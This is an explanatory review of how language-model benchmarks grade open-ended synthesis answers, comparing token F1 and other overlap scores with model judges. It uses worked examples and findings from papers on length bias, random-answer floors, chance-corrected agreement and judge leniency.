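# Token F1 and judge-based grading of open-ended synthesis answers in language-model benchmarks

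## How benchmarks score free-form answers

A language-model benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule that turns each answer into a number. The rule is easy to write when the answer is a multiple-choice letter or a year. Many newer benchmarks require free-form answers, such as explanations, research summaries or conclusions drawn from several documents. An answer that combines several pieces of evidence is called a synthesis answer, and it can have many correct wordings. Two scoring methods are common. One counts the words that an answer shares with a stored reference answer, often using a statistic called token F1. In the other, a grader, usually another language model, judges how good the answer is.

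In an invented example, a benchmark asks what three studies show about the effects of free school breakfasts on pupils. The reference answer is: "School breakfasts raise attendance, but they raise test scores only where many pupils would otherwise go hungry." One system gives a nearly identical answer: "School breakfasts raise attendance, but test scores rise only where many pupils would otherwise be hungry." Another gives a paraphrase: "Free morning meals bring more children into class, yet marks improve only in places where families struggle to put food on the table."

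Someone who knew the three studies would presumably give both the near copy and the paraphrase full marks. Token F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the candidate's words found in the reference and the share of the reference's words found in the candidate. The near copy scores 0.85 and the paraphrase 0.10, because the paraphrase shares just two words with the reference, "only" and "where".

### The kinds of scorer

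Exact match, the strictest rule, gives 1 to an answer that is the same string as the reference, usually after some tidying of capitals and spaces, and 0 to anything else. Both breakfast answers get 0. Overlap scores such as token F1, BLEU and ROUGE are less strict because they count shared words or word sequences. Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, trace BLEU to machine translation in 2002 and ROUGE to summarization in 2004, and warn that researchers now use such scores well outside the tasks they were built for. They still consider overlap scores useful where the output is short or has to follow the reference closely. Embedding scores such as BERTScore compare numerical representations of the two texts instead of their words. This helps with paraphrase, but a sentence and its negation can be scored as similar.

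A model judge is a language model prompted to grade an answer. Human graders can do the same job, but they are slower and much more expensive. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), two researchers independently scored machine-written syntheses of a scientific literature. For each of ten themes in a synthesis, they rated writing, depth, veracity, insight and usefulness from 1 to 5, which came to 50 ratings per synthesis per person and 300 in all. Much of the appeal of model judges is that they are cheaper. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) found that a model with a single rubric sometimes matched or beat non-expert human graders, using less than a thousandth of the time and money.

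A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, that a person or a model can apply. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) describes an examination as stored judgment because someone has already decided what a good answer contains and how many points each part is worth.

Some papers report several scores together. *Memory-R2* (2026), a paper on agents that keep a memory of earlier conversations, reports token F1, BLEU-1 and a model judge's correct-or-wrong label for its answers. The judge is instructed to be lenient about differences in date format and about answers longer than the reference, both of which lower overlap scores.

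### One answer or two, with a reference or without

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the judge as a function that takes an instruction and the material to grade, and returns a judgment, sometimes with an explanation. Pointwise grading gives one answer a score or a label, pairwise grading gives a preference between two answers, and listwise grading ranks several.

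Pointwise scores always yield a preference, but it may not match the one the same judge would state on seeing both answers together. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two OpenAI judge models on 29 tasks, with 50 pairwise and 50 pointwise trials per question. The judges often picked a winner even when their own average scores were nearly equal. Similarly, a judge forced to choose between the two breakfast answers would pick one, but that would not show that the other was wrong. Pairwise grading also needs a second answer, and Dev and colleagues point out that some evaluations do not have one.

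The other choice is whether the grader sees a reference answer. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that, for short answers, judges without a reference tend to credit wrong answers, while judges that rely only on a reference inherit its gaps. How much a reference helps seems to depend on the task, as a final answer is easier to check against a reference than insight is. Chen and colleagues asked judges whether the final answer of a long chain of reasoning was correct, and a reference raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy from 0.60 to 0.89. When the same model compared the insight of clinical systematic reviews, a reference raised its accuracy only from 0.46 to 0.48. GPT-5.2, GLM-5.1 and Qwen3-Max showed the same contrast.

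### Why a synthesis is harder to score than a fact

Short factual answers also cause grading problems, but limited ones. In an example from *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), the stored answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation" and the model replies "the FBI". Exact match marks the reply wrong, while a model judge recognizes that the two answers are the same. Someone could also fix the problem by hand, because there are only a few acceptable variants to list.

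A model judge can grade short answers very well when they are clearly correct or clearly wrong. *SanSi* (2026), a paper on a question-answering system, reports a judge that sorted answers into correct, partial, hedged (several candidates, one of them right) and wrong. The judge passed all 9,144 answers that matched the reference exactly and failed all 499 that the researchers had moved to a different question. Both checks cover easy cases. The labels "partial" and "hedged" exist because even short answers can fall between correct and wrong, and most of the difficulty in grading synthesis answers lies in these intermediate cases.

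The obvious problem in scoring free-form answers is that a correct answer can be worded in too many ways to list in advance. This is true of a conclusion about school breakfasts, and even more so of a paragraph that weighs a body of medical trials. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that calls for the second kind of answer, with 9,214 questions as of October 2026. Its reference answers are the authors' conclusions from Cochrane reviews, in which experts summarize from a few to hundreds of studies on a clinical question.

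An answer can also be partially correct. For example, a system might report the gain in attendance but omit the condition on test scores, which is the more interesting part. *LabOPBench* (2026), a benchmark of laboratory decisions, handles such cases with four score levels. An answer with the right core judgment but missing evidence or verification steps gets 2 out of 3. An answer that makes relevant observations but doesn't reach the core judgment gets 1. The levels are sensible, but someone has to decide which judgment is the core one for each question.

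The hardest problem is grading an answer that the reference's author did not think of. Suppose a system reads the three breakfast studies and notices that test scores improved only in the studies that lasted more than a year. If true, this may be a better answer than the reference, but a grader comparing the two will find no match. *LabOPBench* instructs question writers to record alternative phrasings and scientifically equivalent routes to an answer, but this covers only the alternatives they can foresee.

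Some benchmark builders avoid scoring free-form answers by asking for answers that a program can check. For *A Benchmark for Deep Information Synthesis*, Paul, Murphy and colleagues (2026) wrote 120 tasks that require a system to combine several web sources, spending an average of 5.5 hours of expert work on each. They concede that open-form answers with arguments and citations might suit the tasks better, but they require a small table of named values instead. They also kept only the tasks on which a second person independently reached the identical answer. These choices make the scores easier to trust, but the benchmark does not test whether a system can write the conclusion.

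### Reliability and validity

Two terms from educational testing, reliability and validity, help sort complaints about scores. Reliability is how closely repeated or independent gradings of the same answer agree. Validity is how well the evidence supports a given interpretation of the score, such as that a higher number means a better synthesis.

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard model of measurement error, in which an observed score X is a true score T plus a random error E. The reliability coefficient is the variance of T divided by the variance of X, and a researcher can estimate it by scoring the same outputs twice and correlating the two sets of scores. Token F1 has no random error of this kind because the same two texts always give the same score, though its average can still shift with the choice of questions, which is a separate source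 of noise. The threat to validity is systematic error, which repeated scoring doesn't reduce. The paraphrase about breakfasts will score 0.10 every time, which is a valid measure of shared wording but a very poor measure of how well the system understood the studies.

A model judge can also be consistent without measuring quality, as it would be if it always chose the first answer. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judge models and found two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that repeated their verdicts almost perfectly but noticeably favored answers because of their position in the prompt.

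Model judges are usually validated by correlating their grades with human grades. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) doubt that this is sufficient evidence. They looked at three papers that tested model judges on the fluency ratings of SummEval, a well-known summarization benchmark. One used the original definition of fluency with some confusing additions, one used its own definition, and one used none, and their rating scales also differed. Reliability limits the correlation too. Xiao and colleagues explain that, on average, two scores cannot correlate more strongly than the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If human grades have a reliability of 0.64 and a judge's grades 0.81, the expected correlation is at most 0.72, even if the judge measures exactly the right thing.

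### Agreement beyond chance

For pass-or-fail grades the simplest statistic is the share of answers on which two graders agree. It flatters graders who give the same verdict most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a human expert and a model judge each pass 80 of 100 answers and agree on 80. If they had each passed answers independently at random at that rate, they would both pass an answer with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both fail it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. If each grader had passed only half the answers, chance agreement would have been 0.50, and the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60.

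Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, suggest interpreting kappa in terms of disagreement, which many people will find easier. The two graders disagree on 20% of the answers, compared with the 32% expected by chance, so they disagree a little over a third less often than chance would predict.

In the example, the judge and the expert both pass 70 answers, both fail 10, and each passes 10 that the other fails, so they agree on 80% of the answers. If the expert is always right, though, the judge has accepted 10 of the 20 wrong answers, a false acceptance rate of 50%.

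Published figures show similar gaps between raw agreement and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Jung and colleagues had two medical experts and a model judge decide whether a system's conclusion covered each fact in the reference. The experts agreed with each other on 83% of the facts, with a kappa of 0.66, and the judge agreed with them on 85% on average, with a kappa of 0.70. Norman and colleagues report about 85% raw agreement on MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, but a kappa of only about 0.48. Chance correction probably does not explain all of that drop. With two equally common verdicts, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70, and their raw figure excludes comparisons that humans called ties.

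### Single answers and whole systems

Kappa measures answer-level agreement, meaning whether two scoring methods give the same verdict on the same answer. Someone choosing between systems may care more about system-level agreement, meaning whether the two methods rank the systems in the same order by average score. The usual statistic for this is a rank correlation, which runs from 1 for identical orderings to −1 for reversed ones. The two common versions are Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau. When there are no ties, Kendall's tau is the share of system pairs that both methods order the same way minus the share that they order oppositely.

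A model judge can agree poorly with human votes on individual answers and still rank systems much as the voters do. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five model judges decide 4,000 pairwise comparisons among nine chatbots. Each comparison already had a human vote. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed poorly with the individual votes (kappa 0.27) but ranked the chatbots almost as the voters did (tau 0.89), with 34 of the 36 possible pairs in the same order. Errors on single answers cancel in an average if they affect all systems equally, but they do not always cancel. GPT-6 Luna had a kappa of 0.05 and a tau of 0.17, with 21 of the 36 pairs in the same order, which is not much better than a random ranking.

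A high rank correlation can also be easy to achieve. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) points out that, for search engines, adding systems of widely different quality raises the correlation even if the judge cannot separate the best few. Those few are usually the ones people want to compare.

### The several meanings of "F1"

An F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Papers in this field count different things to compute it, and often write "F1" without saying which they mean. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes one use, in which researchers evaluate the judge itself by treating it as a classifier, taking human grades as the true labels, and computing its precision and recall.

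| What is counted | Precision | Recall | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words (token F1) | Share of the candidate's words found in the reference | Share of the reference's words found in the candidate | *Memory-R2* |
| Fields in structured output | Share of the submitted name-and-value pairs that are correct | Share of the required pairs that the system got right | Paul and colleagues |
| Atomic facts, meaning statements of a single piece of information | Share of the answer's facts that the source review supports, reduced for contradictions | Share of the reference's facts that the answer covers | Jung and colleagues |
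| A judge's verdicts | Share of the judge's passes that humans also passed | Share of the humans' passes that the judge also passed | *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* |

The best system in Paul and colleagues' main results has an F1 of 8.97 out of 100, and the best in Jung and colleagues' controlled test has an F1 of 0.337 out of 1. Neither figure measures word overlap, and together they don't show that health questions are easier. F1 can also mislead when it is calculated from a judge's verdicts. In the kappa example, the expert and the judge each pass 80 answers, and 70 of these are the same, so precision and recall are both 70/80 and the judge's F1 is 0.875. The same judge has a kappa of 0.375 and passes half of the wrong answers.

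## What token F1 measures on a long answer

The usual form of token F1 comes from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark with very short answers. For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers to write questions about passages from 536 Wikipedia articles and to highlight the smallest part of the passage that answered each one. For example, the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is the single word "gravity". Dates and other numbers made up about a fifth of the answers the researchers analyzed, and whole clauses made up under 4%.

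Two people who answer a question by highlighting text often choose slightly different words. One might choose "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough". Exact match gives this pair 0, which seems too harsh, while token F1 gives it 0.67. Most of the human disagreements in SQuAD were of this kind. Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one person's answers against other people's and got 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. Partial credit makes sense for spans with slightly different edges. Many benchmarks also use this formula to score paragraphs that a model has written in its own words, which is a very different task.

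### From two texts to one number

The official SQuAD scoring script, hosted on Hugging Face, converts the candidate and reference answers to lower case, removes punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", and splits what remains at the spaces. It then treats each answer as a bag of words, ignoring word order but counting repetitions. A word that occurs twice in the candidate and once in the reference counts as one shared word.

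If the texts share m words, and the candidate has c words and the reference r, then precision is m / c and recall is m / r. Their harmonic mean simplifies to:

F1 = 2m / (c + r)

The score is 0 if the texts share no words. If a question has several reference answers, the script compares the candidate with each and keeps the highest F1. The benchmark's score is the average F1 over all questions, usually multiplied by 100.

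The scoring script doesn't reduce words to their stems, so "delay" and "delays" do not match. "Not" counts for as much as any other word, so leaving it out of a long answer lowers the score very little. Deleting punctuation turns "1.5" into "15", so a tenfold error can get full marks.

ROUGE-1 F1 applies the same formula to single words, with small differences in how it cleans the text, so findings about it apply almost directly to token F1. ROUGE-L replaces the count of shared words with the length of the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order. Languages written without spaces between words need a different rule for splitting text. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), a study of how models recall facts, splits Chinese and Japanese answers into characters and warns that the resulting F1 scores are not comparable with those for other languages.

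### The length ceiling

Two texts cannot share more words than the shorter one contains, so m is at most the smaller of r and c. Putting that into the formula gives an upper limit:

F1 ≤ 2 × min(r, c) / (r + c)

A candidate twice as long as the reference can score a token F1 of at most 0.67. The limit is 0.50 at three times the length and 0.18 at ten times. A candidate reaches these limits only if it contains every word of the reference. The limits are the same for a candidate shorter than the reference by the same factor, which reaches them only if every word it contains is in the reference.

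Token F1's penalty for extra words hardly mattered on SQuAD, where both people and systems picked short spans. Chat models tend to write much more than the reference contains. *L-Eval* (2023), a benchmark of questions about long documents, tested how this affects the score. On a set of questions from Google searches, Claude-100k, an early Anthropic model, got an F1 of 9.84 out of 100, and its answers were on average 135 words longer than the reference. When the prompt included the reference's word count, the average excess fell to 1 word and F1 rose to 57.76.

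The model and the documents were the same in both runs. F1 rose almost sixfold, but Claude's answers did no better with GPT-4 as the judge, which preferred them to a fixed competitor's 56% of the time before the change and 51% after it. Matching the length does not always produce a high F1. On questions about novels and film scripts, the excess length fell from 127 to 0, but F1 rose only from 10.39 to 19.09. Since excess length no longer limited the score, the remaining shortfall must come from different wording or wrong answers, and F1 does not distinguish between them.

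The ceiling can also distort research that uses overlap scores as labels. Studies of hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact) often count an answer as wrong if its ROUGE-L is below 0.3. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3, whether or not they were true. ROUGE-L has the same ceiling as token F1, so a 100-word answer can reach 0.3 only if the reference has at least 18 words, and few reference answers to trivia questions are that long.

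One supposed hallucination detector in that study, effective rank, is a statistic of the model's internal states. On one dataset, it separated right from wrong answers with a score of 0.925 using ROUGE-L labels but 0.678 using a model judge's labels, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the same model, effective rank had a correlation of 0.80 with answer length, so it was probably detecting long answers, which were marked wrong under ROUGE-L. Answers the judge labeled wrong also tended to be longer, so length does help predict whether an answer is wrong, but much less than the ROUGE-L labels suggested.

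BERTScore, which compares embeddings instead of words, also penalizes long answers because it computes precision over every token of the candidate, and extra tokens lower it. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, reports a correlation of −0.37 between BERTScore and the ratio of output length to reference length, while a score for factual correctness showed no relation to length. The two scores ranked most of the 39 models consistently but differed on 6, whose average output was more than three times as long as the reference. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (2025) also found that ROUGE-L and BERTScore tend to fall as answers get longer.

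### Wrong answers that outscore right ones

Suppose a company asks why its revenue changed, and the nine-word reference answer is "sales fell because delivery delays drove away repeat customers". The table shows how four invented answers score against it. The extra details in the 30-word answer are all true.

| Candidate answer | Correct? | Shared words | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
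| Regular buyers left when parcels kept arriving late, cutting revenue. | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sales fell because delivery delays drove away repeat customers, most of whom had ordered monthly before July and switched to two rival shops that promised faster shipping at similar prices. | Yes | 9 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Sales rose because delivery delays drove away repeat customers. | No | 8 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
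| Delivery delays fell because repeat customers drove away sales. | No | 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both wrong answers score higher than both correct ones. The last candidate gets a perfect score because it has the same words as the reference in a different order, although it states that deliveries improved and attributes the lost sales to the customers. ROUGE-L takes word order into account, so it would give the last candidate a lower score, but it would still give 0.89 to the answer with "rose".

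Adding three words to a correct answer, however useful they are, can lower its score more than reversing its conclusion would. A candidate of c words that contains all nine reference words scores 18 / (9 + c). At 11 words it scores 0.90, slightly above the answer with "rose". At 12 words it scores 0.86, below that answer.

*Overview of FinMMEval 2026 Task 2* (Xie, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which systems answered 256 questions about companies, using financial statements and news in five languages. Half of the questions asked for a synthesis of the news. Answers could be up to 100 words long, and the organizers ranked the systems by ROUGE-1 F1.

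Chiu (2026), in *IGT @ FinMMEval 2026 Task 2*, describes the system that came third and examines some of its errors. Asked for Johnson & Johnson's ratio of research spending to revenue, the system answered 14.2% instead of the reference's 15.1% because it divided by a different revenue figure from the same filing. That answer scored 0.68. An answer about another company's investment strategy, which Chiu considers accurate but which was longer than the reference, scored 0.31.

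Chiu also raised the score in ways that had little to do with finance. Nearly all the reference answers began with "News Evidence:" or "Financial Statement Evidence:", so Chiu's prompts told the model to begin with the usual label for each type of question. For one type, the prompt also dictated an opening sentence that appears word for word in the references. Using the label on all the synthesis questions added about 0.012 to the score on the development questions. Quoting foreign revenue figures in their original language, as the references do, added another 0.017, although a translated figure is just as correct. These gains are small, but only 0.008 separated the first four teams in the final ranking.

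The score also depends heavily on the type of question. Chiu's system scored 0.58 on research-spending ratios and between 0.30 and 0.33 on the three kinds of synthesis question. Chiu attributes the low synthesis scores to references that phrase similar answers differently, and to a few that seem to belong to other questions. The gap does not show that the system is half as good at synthesis as at arithmetic.

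Two systems can also reach nearly the same F1 with different balances of precision and recall. Chiu's system had an F1 of 30.7, with an average precision of 28.2 and a recall of 40.4, which suggests long answers that covered more of the reference's words. The fourth-placed system had an F1 of 30.4, with a precision of 36.5 and a recall of 30.7. Xie and colleagues caution that none of these figures measures factual correctness, and they recommend that future editions add checks of meaning or human checks of the facts.

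### Off-topic answers on ELI5

Scoring errors on a few answers would matter less if they averaged out over a whole benchmark. One way to test whether they do is to submit answers that cannot be right and check their scores.

Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, scored several kinds of answers to questions from ELI5, a set of questions and paragraph-length answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". One kind was a random answer from the training data, written for a different question. Another was the question itself, repeated five times. They compared both with answers from RAG, a system that retrieves documents and writes an answer from them, and from their own system, which then led the public ranking. They also scored human answers against the other human answers to the same question, of which there were 12 on average.

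| Answer submitted | F1, validation set | F1, test set |
|---|---|---|
| Random answer to another question | 17.8 | 17.1 |
| The question, repeated five times | 16.6 | 14.8 |
| RAG | 17.2 | 14.5 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 25.6 | 22.9 |
| Longest human answer | 26.7 | – |
| Best-matching human answer | 29.5 | – |

The organizers keep the test answers secret, so human scores exist only for the validation set. On both sets, the random answers scored higher than RAG's because they were in the right style and presumably shared many common words with the references.

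In ELI5, the scores of irrelevant and excellent answers also fall within a small part of the scale. On the validation set, a random answer scores only 11.7 points below the best-matching human one. On the SQuAD test set, random guessing got an F1 of 4.3 and humans got 86.8, a gap of more than 80 points.

Krishna and colleagues also asked volunteers to choose between their system's answer and the longest human answer. The volunteers preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14% of the time, and the rest were ties. The human answers scored only 1.1 points higher than the system's on F1, and they scored lower on ROUGE-L, at 21.2 to the system's 24.4.

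The human scores might have been higher if people had written their answers independently. Reddit users can read earlier replies before they write, and some will deliberately say something new, which lowers the overlap between good answers. The systems are also old by now, but the score of a random answer doesn't depend on how good the systems are, so the problem it reveals will remain as models improve.

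Longer answers scored higher on ELI5, the opposite of the pattern in *L-Eval*. Krishna and colleagues' system wrote 187 tokens on average and got a ROUGE-L of 24.4. When they kept only the first tenth of each answer, ROUGE-L fell to 17.4, because the references in ELI5 are whole paragraphs and a short answer can match only a small part of one. Repeating the first tenth until it filled the original length raised the score only to 18.2, because the repeated words soon had nothing left to match. A system can therefore score higher by writing long answers with varied vocabulary on ELI5 and brief answers on *L-Eval*, though neither strategy has much to do with answering the question.

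### The random floor in RECOM

In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) ran a larger version of the random-answer test. They took 11,528 questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit, such as "What is the least stressful job?", and had five open models with 7 to 10 billion parameters answer each in under 50 words. The references were the replies posted directly under each question, a median of 14 per question, and for ROUGE they kept the highest score against any reference. To measure how unrelated answers score, they shuffled each model's answers so that every question got an answer to a different question.

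The real answers averaged a ROUGE-1 score of 22.2 to 25.1, depending on the model, and the shuffled answers averaged 15.2. Answers on an unrelated topic therefore scored, on average, about 65% as high as real ones.

Scoring each answer against only its best-matching reply accounts for a lot of this. When there are a dozen or more replies, at least one will usually share some words with any fluent sentence. When Krishnappa and colleagues averaged over all the replies instead, Mistral-7B's score fell from 23.3 to 8.3, and its floor fell from about 16 to about 5. Extra references make the score fairer to answers with unusual wording, but they also raise the score of irrelevant answers.

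The floor also varied with answer length. Qwen2.5's answers averaged 12 words and had a floor of about 13, while Llama 3.1's averaged 33 words and had a floor of about 17. A leaderboard that gave only the real scores, 23.7 for Qwen2.5 and 23.4 for Llama 3.1, would show the models nearly tied, even though Qwen2.5 scored nearly 11 points above its floor and Llama 3.1 only about 6.

### Telling answers apart and telling systems apart

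Krishnappa and colleagues use their shuffled answers to separate two abilities that people want a score to have. The first, which they call validity, is distinguishing real answers from random ones. They acknowledge that this is narrower than the usual meaning of validity, since a score that only detects the topic could pass the test. The second is distinguishing a better system from a worse one. They measure both with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

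No score tested was good at both separating real answers from random ones and distinguishing the five models. Cosine similarity, which compares one embedding of the whole answer with one of the whole reply, separated real from random answers clearly (d of about 2) but barely distinguished the models (d below 0.1). BERTScore precision was weaker at spotting random answers (d of about 0.8) but seemed much better at distinguishing models (d of up to 0.63). The overlap scores fell in between. They put every model above its floor, but the largest difference between two models on ROUGE-L was 0.40, and the higher-scoring model's answers were less than half as long as the other's.

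BERTScore precision appeared to succeed mostly because of answer length. Apart from near-ties, it ranked the models by the length of their answers, shortest first. Krishnappa and colleagues fitted a single regression of the score on word count across all the models' answers and compared the residuals. The largest difference between models fell from 0.63 to 0.09.

Length cannot explain the gap between real and random answers in the same way, because the random answers are the same texts paired with different questions. Length is a much bigger problem when people use the score to choose between systems, as they do with leaderboards. Krishnappa and colleagues recommend publishing the random floor with every score, and adding length-adjusted scores whenever candidates are more than twice as long as references.

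They also had three models, Phi-4, Gemma 3 and Yi-1.5, judge the answers to 1,000 of the questions. The judges rated each answer from 1 to 5 on how relevant it was to the question and how well it reflected the posted replies. Real answers scored between 4.1 and 4.6 for relevance, depending on the judge, and shuffled answers scored about 1.2. The values of d ranged from 2.0 to 3.5, so on this test the judges did at least as well as cosine similarity and much better than BERTScore precision.

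The judges also agreed closely with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance but can handle more than two graders, was at least 0.85. But half of the items were shuffled answers that any competent grader would reject, so this figure probably overstates how much the judges would agree if every answer were on topic.

The judges were not much better at telling the five models apart. On how well the answers reflected the replies, the largest d between two models was 0.10 to 0.16, depending on the judge. On relevance it was 0.40 to 0.57, but the ranking again followed length, with the judges favoring longer answers where BERTScore precision had favored shorter ones.

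The five models may be about equally good, in which case a score should not separate them. Krishnappa and colleagues collected no human ratings that could settle this. They also tested only short answers to opinion questions, so the exact figures may not apply to research summaries. Still, anyone who reports an overlap score on long answers could measure the floor on any benchmark in a few minutes.

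### Where overlap scores work well

Token F1 doesn't use a judge model, so it costs almost nothing to run and avoids any bias a judge might have toward answers from related models. Its scores also don't change when a company updates or withdraws a judge. Someone who has kept a system's answers from 2016 can score them again today with the same script and get the same number.

Token F1 is also easy to inspect, because anyone who doubts a score can list the shared words and see where every point came from. That is why Chiu could work out what three label words were worth. The same openness makes the score easy to exploit, but anyone who reads the answers next to the references can see the exploit.

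These advantages matter most when the answers are short or have a fixed format. *BOS Summary* (2026) still uses token F1 and exact match for QuAC, a set of questions whose answers are spans from a text. It scores only the model's text after the marker "Answer:", so any reasoning before it does not lower precision. On QuAC, a model must also decline to answer when at least half of the references mark the question as unanswerable, which a script can easily check.

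Overlap scores can also be used to check a judge's results. *On the Tip of the Tongue* tested whether a cue to the first token of an answer helps models recall facts. It mainly used a judge to grade the replies, then scored the same replies with exact match and token F1. Exact match was lower than the judge's accuracy because it rejected correct answers that contained extra words. But the cue raised F1 for every model, by 13 to 34 points, so the finding did not depend on the judge.

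Even within SQuAD, F1 worked best on the answers that were shortest and varied least in wording. Human F1 on the development set was 95.4 for names of people and 93.9 for dates. It was 84.5 for clauses and 82.4 for verb phrases, although people were only copying words from the same passage.

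## What a model judge measures

A model judge can compare what two answers mean, so it could give full marks to the paraphrase about school breakfasts that scored 0.10 on token F1. But while token F1 depends only on the two texts and a short script, a judge's grade also depends on the judging model, how the prompt describes the task and how a script extracts the grade from the model's reply. Changing any of these can change a system's score even if its answers stay the same.

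### From prompt to grade

*RUMBA* (Shevtsova, Glebkina and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly typical judge. Its questions are about long conversations between a user and an assistant, in Russian and English. The judge's prompt contains the question, the reference answer, the candidate answer, a criterion ("Answer Correctness") and four possible labels. The English prompt also tells the judge to rely on the reference and ignore outside knowledge, since the two can conflict. Other benchmarks give the judge source documents instead of a reference, or a long rubric instead of a single criterion.

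| Label | Meaning | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Wrong or missing answer | Incorrect |
| 1 | Incomplete answer | Incorrect |
| 2 | Same answer as the reference, or an equivalent one | Correct |
| 3 | Right on the main point, with extra details that neither the question nor the reference supports | Correct |

Label 3 is arguably worse than label 2, so averaging the labels would reward unsupported details. Shevtsova and colleagues avoid this by converting every label to correct or incorrect. The conversion also removes partial credit, so an answer that reports the gain in attendance but omits the condition on test scores would count the same as an unrelated answer.

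The judge replies in text, and a script has to extract the verdict. The English judge, DeepSeek-R1, returns a structured reply with separate fields for the verdict and a short explanation. Explanations can help people check a judge, but they don't always match the verdict. The Russian judge is POLLUX, a model trained to grade Russian text. A linguist who studied 77 of its errors found 21 in which the explanation was mostly plausible but the verdict contradicted it.

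Some replies contain no readable verdict, perhaps because the judge refused or did not follow the required format. The grading script can ask again, drop the answer or record a default, and this choice can change the results a lot. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had pairs of judge models debate which of two answers was better. When a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, debated the much stronger GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 0.317 between the opening and final verdicts. But the script recorded "A" whenever it could not read an opening verdict, and it did not save the replies or count the failures, so it is unclear how much of the rise, if any, came from these defaults.

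Suppose 40 of 100 opening replies were unreadable and A was the better answer in half of those pairs. The default verdict would be right on 20 of the 40. If the judge then gave readable and correct verdicts on all 40, accuracy would rise by 20 points even if no judge had revised a verdict. Yang and colleagues cannot tell how much of their gain came from this, so they treat the gain as only suggestive. They recommend saving every reply, reporting how many were readable and stating the default. When they compare two judges directly, they use only the items on which both gave a readable verdict.

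### Settings that belong to the judge

The judge model is the most obvious setting. On LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs meant to mislead judges, Yang and colleagues found that the accuracy of Qwen3 models rose from 0.46 at 1.7 billion parameters to 0.68 at 32 billion. On PandaLM, which covers a broader range of tasks, the smallest model scored 0.78 and the largest 0.77. Successive releases of another model, MiniMax M2, did not differ reliably on any of the sets. A newer or larger judge may therefore be no better for a particular benchmark.

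A judge that does well on one kind of question may do poorly on another. In Norman and colleagues' tests of 21 judges, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on the human preferences in MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers. They recommend checking a judge on at least one benchmark of each kind.

The wording of the prompt can also affect a judge's grades. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) asked models to grade trivia answers against references with a single word, "correct" or "incorrect". They tried four prompts, from 45 to 301 tokens long. The three best judges agreed with people about equally well under all four and gained slightly from detailed guidelines, while the others tended to get worse as the instructions got longer. Those models are old now, but Yang and colleagues also found that stronger judges were less sensitive to wording.

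Judges also differ in leniency. Thakur and colleagues assume that a judge gives the right verdict with probability P<sub>c</sub> and otherwise guesses, with probability P<sub>+</sub> of guessing "correct". The false acceptance rate is then:

false acceptance rate = (1 − P<sub>c</sub>) × P<sub>+</sub>

Llama 2 70B had an estimated P<sub>c</sub> of 0.66 and P<sub>+</sub> of 0.99, so it would accept 34% of wrong answers and reject almost no right ones. JudgeLM 7B had a similar P<sub>c</sub>, 0.68, but its P<sub>+</sub> was only 0.19, so it would accept 6% of wrong answers and reject 26% of right ones. A system that answered 60% of the questions correctly would score about 73% with Llama 2 70B as the judge and 47% with JudgeLM 7B.

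The usual check for leniency is to give the judge answers known to be wrong. Thakur and colleagues submitted "Yes" and "Sure" as answers to every question, and some judges, notably Llama 2 70B, accepted a significant number of them. Rejecting such answers is weak evidence that a judge is strict, because near misses are much harder to catch. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that left out required detail, such as "Edward" for "Edward VI". Synthesis answers are often partly right, so a useful test needs to include near misses.

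Finally, a judge may give different verdicts when it grades the same answer twice. Norman and colleagues found this even with the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, set to zero. Agreement between repeated runs, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, averaged 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on JudgeBench, where 1 is perfect agreement.

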